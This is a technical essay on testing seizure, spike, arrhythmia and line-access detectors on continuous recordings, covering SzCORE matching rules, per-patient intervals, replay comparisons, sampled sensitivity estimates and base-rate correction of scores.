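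4. Fix every setting beforehand. The list includes the step, the smoothing, the threshold and the rules for forming and matching alerts. Pale and colleagues want researchers to report such choices whenever they publish a model's performance. If a team tries ten thresholds on the test patients and reports the best, the test has become part of development, so it should choose the threshold on continuous recordings from other patients. It also has to settle on one model. *LookAroundNet* reports scores averaged over five separately trained models, which is a fair way to judge a method, but a ward would normally run just one of them.

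5. Turn windows into alerts by the rule the ward will use. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) counts a detection only when at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments are positive. This removes isolated errors. With a one-second step, however, it also delays the alert by at least seven seconds after the first positive window, and it discards any event that makes fewer than eight windows positive.

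6. Match the alerts to the events and report sensitivity, precision and false alarms per day, each with an interval calculated by patient.

The *Actionwave* tests follow several of these rules, including a strict cutoff that keeps later data out of each prediction. However, the models predict at scheduled times and the tests don't convert those predictions into a stream of alerts, so these are not replay tests.

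### Matching detections to seizures

The last step is to count matches between the model's detections and the expert's marks, and the matching rules can change the score as much as a new model would. The order in which software applies the SzCORE rules also matters, and *EEGAgentBench* gives it in full. The software first merges events less than 90 seconds apart, separately for the expert's marks and the model's detections, and then splits those longer than five minutes. After that, it extends the expert's events by the tolerances of 30 seconds before and 60 seconds after. An extended event counts as found if any detection overlaps it, and a detection that overlaps none counts as false.

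Each rule has a clinical reason. Detectors often respond to subtle changes in the EEG shortly before the marked start or after the marked end of a seizure, and an early alarm would be useful. Most seizures do not follow each other within seconds, so two marks close together probably belong to one seizure. Seizures rarely last more than five minutes, and doctors class those that do as status epilepticus. The 90 seconds are the sum of the two tolerances, so a detection before a seizure and one after it, both outside the tolerances, are always too far apart to merge. Merging therefore cannot turn two wrong detections into a correct one.

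The following invented hour of EEG contains two seizures and five detections.

| Time (minutes:seconds) | Expert's marks | Model's detections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00–10:40 | Seizure | |
| 10:50–11:10 | | Detection |
| 20:00–20:10 | | Detection |
| 20:50–21:00 | | Detection |
| 21:40–21:50 | | Detection |
| 30:00–37:00 | Seizure | |
| 31:00–32:00 | | Detection, during the second seizure |

Under the SzCORE rules, the detection at 10:50 counts for the first seizure because it comes within 60 seconds after the seizure ends. The three detections around 20:00 merge into one false alarm. The seven-minute seizure splits into a five-minute piece, which the model detects, and a two-minute piece, which it misses. The table below gives the score for the same hour when one or more rules change.

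| Rules | Found | Missed | False | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SzCORE | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% | 24 |
| No tolerance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 48 |
| No merging | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 40% | 72 |
| No splitting | 2 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 67% | 24 |
| No tolerance, merging or splitting | 1 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 20% | 96 |
| No tolerance, and a detection must cover half of the event | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 72 |

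The model's output is the same in every row, but its sensitivity ranges from 0% to 100% and its false alarms from 24 to 96 a day. Using a single hour with two seizures exaggerates these differences, but each change would go in the same direction in a longer recording.

Splitting keeps a model from getting near-perfect scores by reporting a seizure continuously, although in this example it also means the model loses credit for a seizure that most doctors would say it had found. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, a study of how to score seizure detection in newborns, point out that under any-overlap matching, a model that reports a seizure continuously gets perfect sensitivity and perhaps a single long false detection. In the example, without splitting, such a model's hour-long detection overlaps both seizures, so it has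 no false detections and scores 100% for sensitivity and precision. With splitting, the detection becomes twelve pieces, seven of which touch no seizure, and precision falls to 30%, which is still generous for a model that reports a seizure the whole time.

For this reason, Kljajic and colleagues want event scores reported alongside measures of time, such as seizure burden, the number of minutes of seizure per hour. In the example, the expert's marks come to 7.7 minutes and the model's to 1.8. Compared second by second, the model has a sensitivity of 13% and a precision of 55%, because it detects only 60 of the 460 seizure seconds and marks 110 seconds in all. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) describes a compromise between the two kinds of score, called time-aligned scoring, which weights each match by how much of the event the detection covers.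 The one-minute detection would then earn only about 14% of the credit for the seven-minute seizure.

The right tolerance depends on what the detections are for. A doctor who reviews a recording the next day loses little if a mark is 50 seconds late. A nurse who must reach the patient during a 40-second seizure cannot use an alert that sounds after the seizure ends, although SzCORE would count that alert as correct. Dan and colleagues expect some users to adapt the parameters. A team that tests live alerts could keep the standard score for comparison and also report the share of seizures for which the alert came in time.

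SzCORE's count of false alarms can differ from the number of alerts staff would receive. If a model wrongly reports a seizure for 12 minutes, the framework counts three false events, but the monitor may have sounded once. If staff silence an alarm and it returns two minutes later, they have heard two alarms. The team should therefore also count notifications as the ward's software would issue them.

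### Averages and intervals by patient

Suppose a model is tested on ten patients. One has 40 seizures, and the model finds 38 of them. The other nine have one seizure each, and the model finds three of those nine. Pooled over all seizures, sensitivity is 84% (41 of 49). Averaged over patients, it is 40%. The pooled figure measures the share of all seizures detected, while the average is closer to what a new patient can expect. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues add up the counts for each patient, calculate that patient's scores and then average the scores over patients.

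Averaging by patient requires rules for patients with no alerts or no events. If the model raises no alert for a patient, precision is zero divided by zero. The competition set it to zero, which penalises a model for raising no alerts. Sensitivity is undefined for a patient without events, so a team has to leave that patient out of the sensitivity average but still count the patient's false alarms.

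Confidence intervals should also be calculated with the patient as the unit. The 1.4 million windows in *Actionwave* come from 29,733 patients, an average of about 47 each, and an interval calculated as if every window were separate evidence will be much too narrow. Peng and colleagues use a bootstrap over patients. They draw as many patients as the test contained, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the score for this sample, repeat both steps many times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

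The difference can be large for false alarms, because one patient with a faulty sensor can cause most of them. For example, 30 patients monitored for one day each might have 60 false alarms in total, with 45 from one patient, one each from 15 others, and none from the remaining 14. The average is two per patient per day. If the alarms were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. A bootstrap over patients gives roughly 0.4 to 5, because the noisy patient is missing from some draws and appears three times in others. The team should also publish the counts for each patient, because the average and interval don't show that 29 of the 30 patients had at most one false alarm.

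Such an interval reflects only the uncertainty from which patients were sampled. It is calculated with the trained model held fixed, as Peng and colleagues note, and provides no information about other hospitals or devices.

### The SickKids replay

In 2024, Nagaraj and colleagues published an unusually direct comparison of testing on segments and testing by replay. They tested their line-access models on held-out segments, then ran them over continuous recordings. The arterial-line replay used recordings from one bed, with 548 labelled accesses between July 2016 and March 2018. They also trained models for central venous lines, which run into a large vein. That replay used recordings from two beds, with 407 labelled accesses in total in the first half of 2022. The table gives recall (sensitivity) for each window length.

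| Window | Arterial line, segments | Arterial line, replay | Central line, segments | Central line, replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 97.9% | 91.7% | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 seconds | 99.1% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 91.1% |
| 30 seconds | 99.2% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 60 seconds | 99.0% | 81.9% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| 100 seconds | 92.4% | 17.4% | 97.3% | 78.1% |
| 120 seconds | 94.8% | 28.6% | 95.2% | 80.3% |

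With 100-second windows, the arterial-line model's recall fell by 75 percentage points in the replay, from nearly complete to below half, while the 30-second model lost less than four points. Nagaraj and colleagues divided the replay into five consecutive periods, and recall at 100 seconds had a standard deviation of 13 points across them. That variation is far too small to explain the 75-point drop, but large enough to make the gap between 20 and 30 seconds uninformative. The replay figures for 10 and 20 seconds are also identical in every column of the published table, which may be a copying error.

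In replay, the 100-second arterial model failed only by missing events. Its precision was 100%, and its false positive rate rounded to zero. A team that looked only at false alarms would have ranked it best of the six models.

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that a model using long windows misses short accesses because they take up little of the window. Accesses last from ten seconds to several minutes. But this alone doesn't explain why the same model did so well on segments of the same length. A likely reason is that short accesses were absent from both the training and test segments, so the model first encountered them in the replay. According to the published segment counts, the roughly 1,800 labelled arterial accesses produced 11,053 positive segments of 10 seconds, but only 489 of 100 seconds. Even if each of the 489 came from a different access, most accesses supplied none. The counts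 fit a rule that kept only windows lying entirely, or almost entirely, inside an access, which would have excluded the short ones.

The central-line data support this reading. Their positive 100-second segments cover 79% as much time as the 10-second ones, compared with 44% for arterial lines, so fewer central-line accesses were too short to fill a 100-second segment. Recall at 100 seconds also fell much less than for arterial lines, from 97.3% to 78.1%. This reading is inferred from totals, and recall by access length would settle it.

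Results on segments were a poor guide to which window length would work best in replay. For arterial lines, the 30- and 60-second windows performed almost equally on segments but were almost 14 points apart in replay. For central lines, the 120-second window had the highest accuracy on segments and the second lowest in replay. The team had set a target of more than 90% for accuracy, precision and recall, with a false positive rate below 10%. Of the four central-line windows that met this target on segments, only the 60-second window also met it in replay. The 20-second window met it only in replay. However, the window with the highest recall was the same in both tests, at 30 seconds for arterial lines and 60 seconds for central lines. Nagaraj and colleagues recommend using replay to choose the window length, though they later used 60 seconds for both lines in their live run.

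The segment test did not always give better results than replay. The 10-second central-line model flagged 19.7% of non-event segments but 0.1% of non-event windows in replay. The team had deliberately included unrelated artefacts among the non-event segments, while ordinary hours of recording contain far more signal that is easy to classify. Smoothing and a different threshold may also have lowered the rate in replay.

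Those two changes limit what the comparison can prove, because the tests differed in more than their data:

- In replay, the team averaged the scores of overlapping windows. The segments did not overlap, so each had a single score. Averaging can pull a brief high score below the threshold.
- The replay had its own matching rules: the 30-second margin for false positives, and no penalty for a negative window during an access if another window had found that access. Both rules favour the model. They also mean that recall was not exactly the share of accesses found, since a long access can fill several windows.
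- For each of the five periods, the team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the other four. It searched only from 0.5 to 1, so if the segment test used the usual 0.5, the replay threshold could only be the same or stricter. A lower one might have recovered some of the missed accesses, and with a precision of 100% the 100-second model had room for it.
- The thresholds came from the same bed as the test, and for most periods partly from later recordings. A hospital that installs the model in a new bed would not have those labels.

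The first and third differences could explain part of the lost recall, but probably not all of it, because the same procedure barely hurt the 30-second model's performance. To separate the effects, the team could score the old segments with the replay threshold, or report the replay results before and after smoothing.

### When nobody can label everything

Nagaraj and colleagues could count missed accesses because an observer had watched the whole period. Most teams have thousands of hours of recordings that nobody has fully labeled, but they can still estimate sensitivity if experts review every alert and a random sample of the remaining time.

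Suppose a model runs over 10,000 hours of recordings and raises 240 alerts. The experts find that 60 alerts match 60 separate events and the other 180 are false. Precision is therefore 25%. The recordings cover about 417 patient-days, so the model raised about 0.43 false alarms per patient-day. Neither calculation involves sampling, because the experts reviewed every alert.

The experts then review 500 hours drawn at random from the time without alerts and find two events that the model missed. If A is the number of events found through alerts, m the number missed in the sample, t the hours sampled and T the hours without alerts, then

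sensitivity ≈ A / (A + m × T/t).

Alerts take up little time, so T is close to 10,000 and each missed event in the sample stands for 20 in the whole recording. This gives an estimated 40 missed events in total, and so an estimated sensitivity of 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%.

Two events are too few for a precise estimate. For a count of two, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Multiplying by 20 gives between 5 and 145 missed events, so the sensitivity could be from 29% to 93%. Reviewing four times as many hours would narrow this range only moderately. If the experts found eight missed events in 2,000 hours, the estimate would still be 60%, with a range of about 43% to 78%. Both ranges assume that missed events occur independently. If the two events came from one patient, the true uncertainty is greater, so it helps to spread the sampled hours over as many patients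 as possible.

The sample should include patients who never set off an alert. Ideally, reviewers should not be able to tell which clips came from alerts, because they may be more likely to see a seizure in a clip if they know the model flagged it. The team can cut clips with and without alerts to the same length and mix them. The reviewing time depends on how detailed the labels must be. The software-assisted reviewers covered six hours of critical care EEG in 3.3 minutes, and at that speed 500 hours of recordings would take less than five hours. The beat-by-beat ECG labels took ten reader-hours per hour of recording, so one reader would need 5,000 hours to label 500 hours in that detail.

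Teams can focus their review on hours when the model almost raised an alert if they divide the number of missed events found in each group of hours by the share of that group they reviewed. For example, the score might come close to the threshold in 500 of the 10,000 hours. Experts review 250 of these and find 15 missed events, then review 250 of the other 9,500, the quiet hours, and find none. The estimate is 30 missed events and a sensitivity of 67%. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the quiet hours. Finding nothing in 250 hours is compatible with a rate of 3 missed events per 250 hours, which would mean 114 more missed events and a sensitivity of 29%. The model can score near zero during an event, and only a large sample of quiet hours can rule out many such misses.

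The 3/n limit for a test without errors also applies to false alarms, with n counting patient-days instead of windows, as long as false alarms occur independently. A test with no false alarms in 30 patient-days therefore still allows a rate of up to about 0.1 per patient-day, which would be two false alarms a day on a ward with 20 monitored beds.

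## What continuous tests have found in seizure detection and ambulatory ECG

Large tests on long recordings have given very different results for seizure detectors and heart-rhythm models. Dan and colleagues held a competition on continuous EEG in early 2025, and the winning algorithm found an average of 37% of each patient's seizures. DeepRhythmAI found 98.6% of critical arrhythmias in an ECG study that Johnson and colleagues published the same year. Part of this difference arises because the two studies counted successes differently.

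### The SzCORE competition

Nineteen teams submitted 30 finished algorithms, and 28 of them ran on the full test set. The organisers ran the software themselves and kept the recordings private, so nobody could tune a model on the test patients. The recordings came from 65 patients at the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Denmark, who each spent 18 to 98 hours on the monitor. The recordings total 4,360 hours and contain 398 seizures, or about 2.2 per day of recording. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Every patient had at least one seizure, so the test doesn't measure false alarms in people who have none.

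The table shows ten of the 28 results under the SzCORE scoring rules, alongside the F1 scores the developers reported from their own tests.

| Algorithm | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives per day | Developers' own F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sz Transformer | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1 | None given |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 | 68% |
| S4Seizure, version 1 | 27% | 49% | 19% | 7 | 62–70% |
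| HySEIZa, version 1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 | 66% |
| zhu-transformer | 19% | 46% | 12% | 24 | 11–51% |
| eventNet | 14% | 60% | 8% | 20 | 22–52% |
| Channel-adaptive | 7% | 6% | 8% | 1 | 78% |
| Random Forest | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 | 80% |
| ConvNet | 3% | 75% | 1% | 163 | 80–90% |
| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 | 76% |

A 2025 preprint of the same study reported the same sensitivity for the winner, Sz Transformer, but a precision of 45% and an F1 of 43%. The difference is probably due to a rule in the 2026 version that sets precision to zero for any patient in whom an algorithm reports no seizures. The preprint states no such rule and may have left these patients out of the average. If that explains the whole change in precision, Sz Transformer reported no seizures in about 23 of the 65 patients (45% × 42/65 ≈ 29%, the 2026 precision).

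The way F1 is calculated also seems to have changed. The 2026 scores are all within about a point of an F1 calculated from average sensitivity and average precision. Calculated this way, the preprint's F1 would be 41%, two points lower than the figure it reported.

When Dan and colleagues ranked the algorithms separately for each patient, the winner did not have the best average rank. HySEIZa version 1 did, although it was statistically indistinguishable from seven others, including the winner. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five entries detected any seizures.

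Models with the same F1 can also differ in how many seizures they miss and how many false alarms they raise, which matters on a ward. Versions 1 and 2 of S4Seizure differ only in their threshold, and both had an F1 of 27%. Version 1 found 49% of seizures with 7 false positives a day, while version 2 found 30% with 2.

Dan and colleagues conclude that the winning entry surpassed earlier methods, but the evidence is weak. The leading algorithm in Neureka, a 2020 competition, detected 12% of seizures at a similar false-alarm rate, but it was tested on different recordings and scored under different rules. In a separate study with slightly more lenient scoring, the commercial program Encevis 1.7 had an F1 of 44%, which is level with the winning entry's F1 in the preprint and well above the one in the 2026 version.

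### How much of the gap comes from selection

Nearly all the developers who reported an F1 score reported one much higher than their competition score. Three gave wide ranges, apparently because they tested on several datasets, and the low end of each range was fairly close to the competition score. For eegwavenet, the range was 2–31% and the competition score was 2%.

The developers' tests differed from the competition in several ways. Developers often tested on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on, so the hospital and equipment stayed the same, and they used their own scoring. Some published scores for seizure detectors also exclude difficult patients. Kartali and colleagues got their worst results on four CHB-MIT patients whom other researchers had excluded from their studies.

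Dan and colleagues also tested each open-source entry on other datasets that it had not been trained on. The algorithm and scoring stayed the same, but the patients and hospital were new each time. On SeizeIT1, which is also continuous, most scores were similar to those on the Danish recordings; the winner scored 36% on SeizeIT1 and 32% on the Danish data. On the Siena dataset, which includes only some of the original recordings, all five algorithms with a score did better than on the Danish data.

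Siena has 8.8 seizures per 24 hours, four times the Danish rate. The higher rate raises precision, and therefore F1, even if an algorithm detects the same share of seizures and produces the same number of false positives a day. The two middle columns below give the F1 expected at each seizure rate, calculated from the algorithm's sensitivity and false positives in the competition.

| Algorithm | Danish data, published | Danish rate, calculated | Siena's rate, calculated | Siena, published |
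| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zhu-transformer | 19% | 7% | 22% | 48% |
| eventNet | 14% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| SeizUnet | 11% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| DynaSD | 6% | 6% | 19% | 17% |
| eegwavenet | 2% | 2% | 6% | 13% |

The seizure rate accounts for the whole rise in F1 for SeizUnet and DynaSD, and roughly half of it for the other three. The rest could come from easier seizures, cleaner signal or different equipment. The calculation is crude because it pools all patients, while the published scores average over them. This is probably why it gives zhu-transformer 7% on the Danish data, where the published score is 19%. Siena also has only 14 patients and 47 seizures.

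A low seizure rate can't explain missed seizures, because sensitivity doesn't depend on how often seizures occur. The winner's strict threshold probably explains some of its misses, since DeepSOZ-HEM and HySEIZa found about 60% of seizures, with 13 or 14 false positives a day. But all of the top five failed in 15 patients, which suggests that some people's seizures look unlike anything in the training data. That would be a difference between patients, so continuous training data from other people might not have helped.

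Short seizures were harder to detect. Seizures that fewer than a quarter of the algorithms detected had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that more than three quarters detected. Dan and colleagues suggest that brief seizures are too short for the algorithms' windows, which ranged from 1 to 600 seconds. Any overlap with a seizure also counts as a detection, so an algorithm has more chances to detect a long seizure, and some difference in detection would appear whatever the window length.

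The effect of selection in the training data is harder to isolate. Fifteen of the 20 methods trained on the TUH corpus, which EPFL describes as having kept files likely to contain seizures. If that selection were the main cause of failure, the other five methods should have done better, but none had an F1 above 6%. Three of the five trained only on CHB-MIT, which is nearly continuous but has just 23 patients, and the variety of patients in TUH may have mattered more than the hours it left out. The five may also have been weaker designs, or their teams may have cut balanced sets from continuous data, as Kartali and colleagues did. The published list of datasets doesn't include how each team sampled its segments.

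For 91% of the false positives, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms made the same mistake. Dan and colleagues take this to mean that most false positives are peculiar to individual algorithms and don't come from artefacts that mislead every detector. It is also some evidence against a single gap in the shared training data, which might have led the methods trained on TUH to make the same errors. But six of the 28 algorithms produced about three quarters of all the false positives, and an artefact that fooled only those six would still fall below the one-quarter mark.

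Two other studies are consistent with rare events accounting for much of the loss of precision. When Kartali and colleagues moved from balanced segments to the test meant to represent continuous EEG, precision fell by 49 points, while sensitivity fell only from 74% to 65%, although smoothing and new thresholds also affected these figures. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* reports that three published detectors, re-tested under the standard rules, had sensitivity above 90% but precision of only 10–40%. The differences between datasets may be related to how often seizures occurred.

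No published test separates all these causes. The competition's organisers could come close by scoring the 28 algorithms on balanced segments cut from the Danish recordings and comparing these scores with the scores on the whole recordings. The patients, hospital and equipment would be the same in both tests.

### Spike detectors on clips and long recordings

Research on epileptic spikes comes closer to changing one factor at a time. In *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025) compared three models that score one-second windows of EEG. SpikeNet1 is the team's older model, which they had not previously tested on continuous EEG. SpikeNet2a is a new network trained on expert-labelled events. SpikeNet2 is the same network after further training on 52,836 hard negatives, spike-free signals that earlier versions had mistaken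 for spikes.

The first test used 1,671 labelled events from 216 patients. The second used 468 EEGs whose clinical reports mentioned no spikes. It calculated a modified AUC from the false positives per hour on these EEGs and the sensitivity on labelled events. All the data came from the same group of Boston hospitals.

| Model | AUC on labelled events | Modified AUC with long EEGs |
| --- | --- | --- |
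| SpikeNet1 | 0.760 | 0.990 |
| SpikeNet2a | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| SpikeNet2 | 0.973 | 0.997 |

SpikeNet2a was clearly better than SpikeNet1 on the labelled events but worse on the long EEGs. A likely reason is that SpikeNet2a had trained only on moments picked out for labelling, which leave out most of what a continuous recording contains. The improvement from SpikeNet2a to SpikeNet2 is strong evidence that the choice of non-events for training affects false alarms, because the network and the hospitals stayed the same. At 90% sensitivity, SpikeNet1 made 52 false detections an hour and SpikeNet2 made nine, which is still 216 a day.

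However, this was not a full replay test. Nobody marked every spike in the long recordings, so sensitivity was measured on selected events. False positives were counted only in people without reported spikes, and patients with spikes may have other abnormal activity that causes more errors.

A third test shows that the choice of non-events can matter a lot even when the hospital changes. On 3,296 labelled events from an outside group, the Human Epilepsy Project, SpikeNet1 had an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.760 on events from its developers' own hospitals. It also beat SpikeNet2, which had 0.942. The non-spike examples in the outside data were random stretches that no expert had marked, and the team had removed ambiguous events. Both choices probably made the test easier for SpikeNet1, enough to outweigh the added difficulty of new hospitals.

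Newer studies also use long recordings. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), which tests a model with a memory for earlier signal, divides CHB-MIT into 117,553 windows of 30 seconds, 0.456% of which contain seizure activity. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve alongside the 0.0046 expected from random guessing, so readers can recognise a weak result. It also warns that seizures cluster in certain recordings, so a model could use the identity of the recording to help predict a window's label. It merges neighbouring positive windows when counting false alarms, which favours long detections, a bias that Kljajic and colleagues criticise.

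In one *EEGAgentBench* case, the language model GPT-5.6-sol used analysis tools to search an hour of a child's EEG. It scanned in 15-second steps because 10-second steps would have exceeded the tool's output limit. It classed an early stretch of large waves as movement and missed the first seizure. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that rejecting artefacts can also mean missing true events.

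### DeepRhythmAI on two weeks of ECG

Johnson and colleagues tested whether DeepRhythmAI could replace the technicians who read ECGs from wearable monitors. Doctors would then check only the episodes the model selected. The 14,606 patients wore their monitors for 14 days on average. The table covers the five critical arrhythmias, with the model's result first in each cell and the technicians' second.

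| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atrial fibrillation, at least 30 seconds | 99.1% / 90.5% | 82.3% / 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles), at least 30 seconds | 97.3% / 62.9% | 70.6% / 65.8% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, at least 10 seconds | 98.0% / 64.4% | 27.2% / 67.7% |
| Asystole, at least 3.5 seconds | 100% / 80.6% | 65.7% / 91.2% |
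| Third-degree block (no signals pass from the upper to the lower chambers), any length | 96.4% / 52.6% | 51.2% / 76.3% |
| Average | 98.6% / 80.3% | 71.3% / 82.7% |

The model missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians in 44.3. But the model made 12 false-positive findings per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for the technicians. That is about one for every six recordings for the model and one for every 14 for the technicians. The false-positive rates leave out cases where one critical arrhythmia was mistaken for another. For ventricular tachycardia, nearly three quarters of the model's findings were wrong, so a doctor would still have to check each one.

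The study team estimated these figures from the strips that the cardiologist panels labelled. For each critical arrhythmia, a program searched recordings in random order for episodes that the model, the technicians or both had marked. It took at most one strip per method from each patient and stopped at 500 strips or when it ran out of recordings. If it had to search 7,303 recordings to find 500 strips, for example, those strips would represent half of the patients, so the team would double the counts to estimate the total.

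This design affects what the results mean in three ways:

- A miss counts only if the reader missed every episode of that arrhythmia in the whole recording. If a patient has 50 episodes of atrial fibrillation, one detection is enough.
- An arrhythmia that both the model and the technicians missed doesn't count at all. If they missed episodes independently, the published sensitivities imply that this happened in only about 0.35% of cases, which would lower the model's 98.6% to 98.3%. The true loss is probably larger, because a faint or noisy episode is hard for both.
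- With at most one strip per patient from each method, the false-positive rate seems to count a patient with 40 false alarms for asystole only once. Doctors could receive more false alarms than 12 per 1,000 patient-days.

The comparison with technicians has biases in both directions. Unlike the model, the technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring. But they worked with an older algorithm, and a better one might have improved their results. The panels could also see and correct the heartbeat positions that DeepRhythmAI had marked, which almost always agreed with the older algorithm's.

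Medicalgorithmics, a Polish company, makes both DeepRhythmAI and the monitor, and at least one of the study's authors is affiliated with it. The study's steering group met without the company's employees, and the statistical analyses followed a plan set in advance. A replication by a group without ties to the company would still be valuable. The EEG competition also had a commercial sponsor, Ceribell, but it only paid for the prizes and gave up any control over how the competition was organised.

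### Why the ECG results look better

Scoring accounts for some of the difference. The patients in the EEG competition had about six seizures each, and under the ECG study's rule, detecting one would be enough to count the patient as detected. The winner's sensitivity under that rule still could not exceed 77%, because it found no seizures in at least 15 of the 65 patients. Its 1.34 false positives a day equal 1,340 per 1,000 patient-days, over 100 times DeepRhythmAI's rate, but the true ratio is smaller because of how the ECG study counted false positives.

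The ECG model's test data probably also differed less from its training data. All the test recordings came from one type of monitor, made by the company that developed the model, and the training recordings may well have come from the same type. Johnson and colleagues warn that results may differ on other signals. The EEG algorithms, by contrast, were tested on patients and a hospital that were not in their training data, and some of the Danish patients wore portable equipment that let them move around.

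The ECG signal is also clearer than scalp EEG. A heartbeat produces a sharp wave of about a millivolt roughly once a second, so software can first find the beats and then look for a change in their rhythm. Scalp EEG is usually tens of microvolts, and a seizure can take many forms. Muscle activity and movement can easily hide or imitate a seizure.

Arrhythmias have more exact definitions, too. In the ECG study, asystole is a pause of at least 3.5 seconds. Seizures have no such minimum duration, and the detector in *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) ignores those shorter than three seconds, partly because neurologists often disagree about them. Experts agree about 81% of the time on whether a whole EEG contains epileptic spikes, according to NeurologyLive's *Automated Network Surpasses Experts in IED Detection on EEG*. But individual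 cardiologists also differ from a consensus panel, so this advantage of ECG is easy to overstate.

DeepRhythmAI was trained on about a hundred times as much data as the TUH corpus contains. Its main components were first trained on 1.7 million five-minute strips, or about 143,000 hours, from a pool of 69,706 recordings, while the TUH corpus has 1,476 hours from 675 patients. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes another ECG network that was trained on 91,232 recordings and had an F1 of 0.837 on its developers' own test set. The review cautions that independent prospective tests remain scarce in this field as well.

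DeepRhythmAI is also evidence that a model trained on segments can work on continuous recordings. Its developers fine-tuned it on 60,549 strips of at most 30 seconds, and it still missed very little in recordings of up to 31 days. They drew those strips from a very large number of patients and added artificial noise to the training data. The same training also produced its weakest result, the 27% precision for ventricular tachycardia. Nobody has published a version without the extra patients or the added noise, so it isn't clear which a seizure detector would need most.

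## Correcting the model and its alerts

If a replay test shows too many false alarms, the team can try other fixes before retraining the model. It can correct the scores for the true base rate, move the threshold, change how positive windows become alerts, or withhold alerts while the signal is poor. These fixes take less work than retraining, which often needs new labels, but they don't make the model better at distinguishing events from the signals it mistakes for them.

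### Correcting scores for the base rate

If the only problem is that events are rarer in use than in training (label shift), one constant corrects every score. With p for the training segments and q for the windows in use,

log [q(1|x) / q(0|x)] = log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] + log [q(1) / q(0)] − log [p(1) / p(0)].

The corrected log-odds of an event equal the model's log-odds, plus the log of the prior odds in use, minus the log of the prior odds in training. The prior odds are the number of event windows divided by the number of non-event windows. In balanced training data they are 1, so the last term is zero. With one 60-second event a day, 6 of 8,640 windows contain the event, so the prior odds in use are 6/8,634, or about 0.0007. A model trained on balanced data that gives a score of 0.95 is giving odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying 19 by 0.0007 gives corrected odds of 0.013, a chance of about 1.3%.

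| Score after balanced training | Corrected chance of an event |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.07% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 6.4% |
| 0.999 | 41% |
| 0.9993 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 87% |

Only scores above about 0.9993 reach 50% after correction. A team that kept every event window and a random 1% of the others can correct the model's predicted odds by dividing them by 100, as long as events are as common in use as they were in the original recordings.

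The correction doesn't change the ranking of windows. Suppose a type of artefact that was missing from training scores 0.9995 and a real seizure scores 0.999. Their corrected probabilities of seizure are 58% and 41%, so any threshold low enough to catch the seizure also flags the artefact.

If the scores are used only to trigger alerts, correcting them is equivalent to raising the threshold. But staff can interpret a corrected score as the chance of an event and weigh the harm of missing one against the harm of a false alarm. If a missed event is as bad as 20 false alarms, the model should alert whenever the chance of an event exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. That chance corresponds to a score of 0.986 on the balanced model's scale.

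All this assumes that the original scores are accurate probabilities for the training data. Neural networks often give poorly calibrated scores, and Sun and colleagues found that calibrating them first was important. With two classes, their method amounts to dividing the log-odds by one constant and adding another, both fitted on held-out segments. Scores very close to 1 are hard to check this way. In balanced data, only 7 in 10,000 windows with a score of 0.9993 should be non-events, so a few thousand held-out segments are too few to confirm the score.

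Good calibration may also not carry over to a new hospital. In *Multi-center Assessment of CNN-Transformer with Belief Matching Loss for Patient-independent Seizure Detection*, Peh, Thangavel and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on TUH with a loss function designed to improve calibration. When the network scored single EEG channels, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points on TUH, depending on window length, and 14 to 27 points on the children in CHB-MIT. Some of the increase may come from the labels, if they applied to the whole EEG and not to each channel.

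### Estimating the base rate without labels

The correction needs the base rate in use, which a team can count in a labelled sample of continuous recordings. Sun and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct the score of every unlabelled window using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores. This average is the new estimate.
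4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The method assumes that events and non-events produce the same signals in use as in training, and small departures from this assumption can cause large errors when events are rare. Suppose a model outputs only "positive" or "negative", with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on held-out segments. On a ward where six windows a day (0.07%) contain events, the model flags 5.06% of windows, and the method estimates the base rate correctly. If movement artefacts raise the false positive rate from 5% to 6%, the method treats the extra positives as a sign of more events and estimates a base rate of 1.2%, which is 17 times too high.

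Chance also makes the estimate unreliable. Even if the windows were independent, an estimate from one patient-day would have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, nearly four times the base rate. Graded scores contain more information than yes-or-no outputs, but they rely on the same assumption. Counting rare events in a labelled sample is safer.

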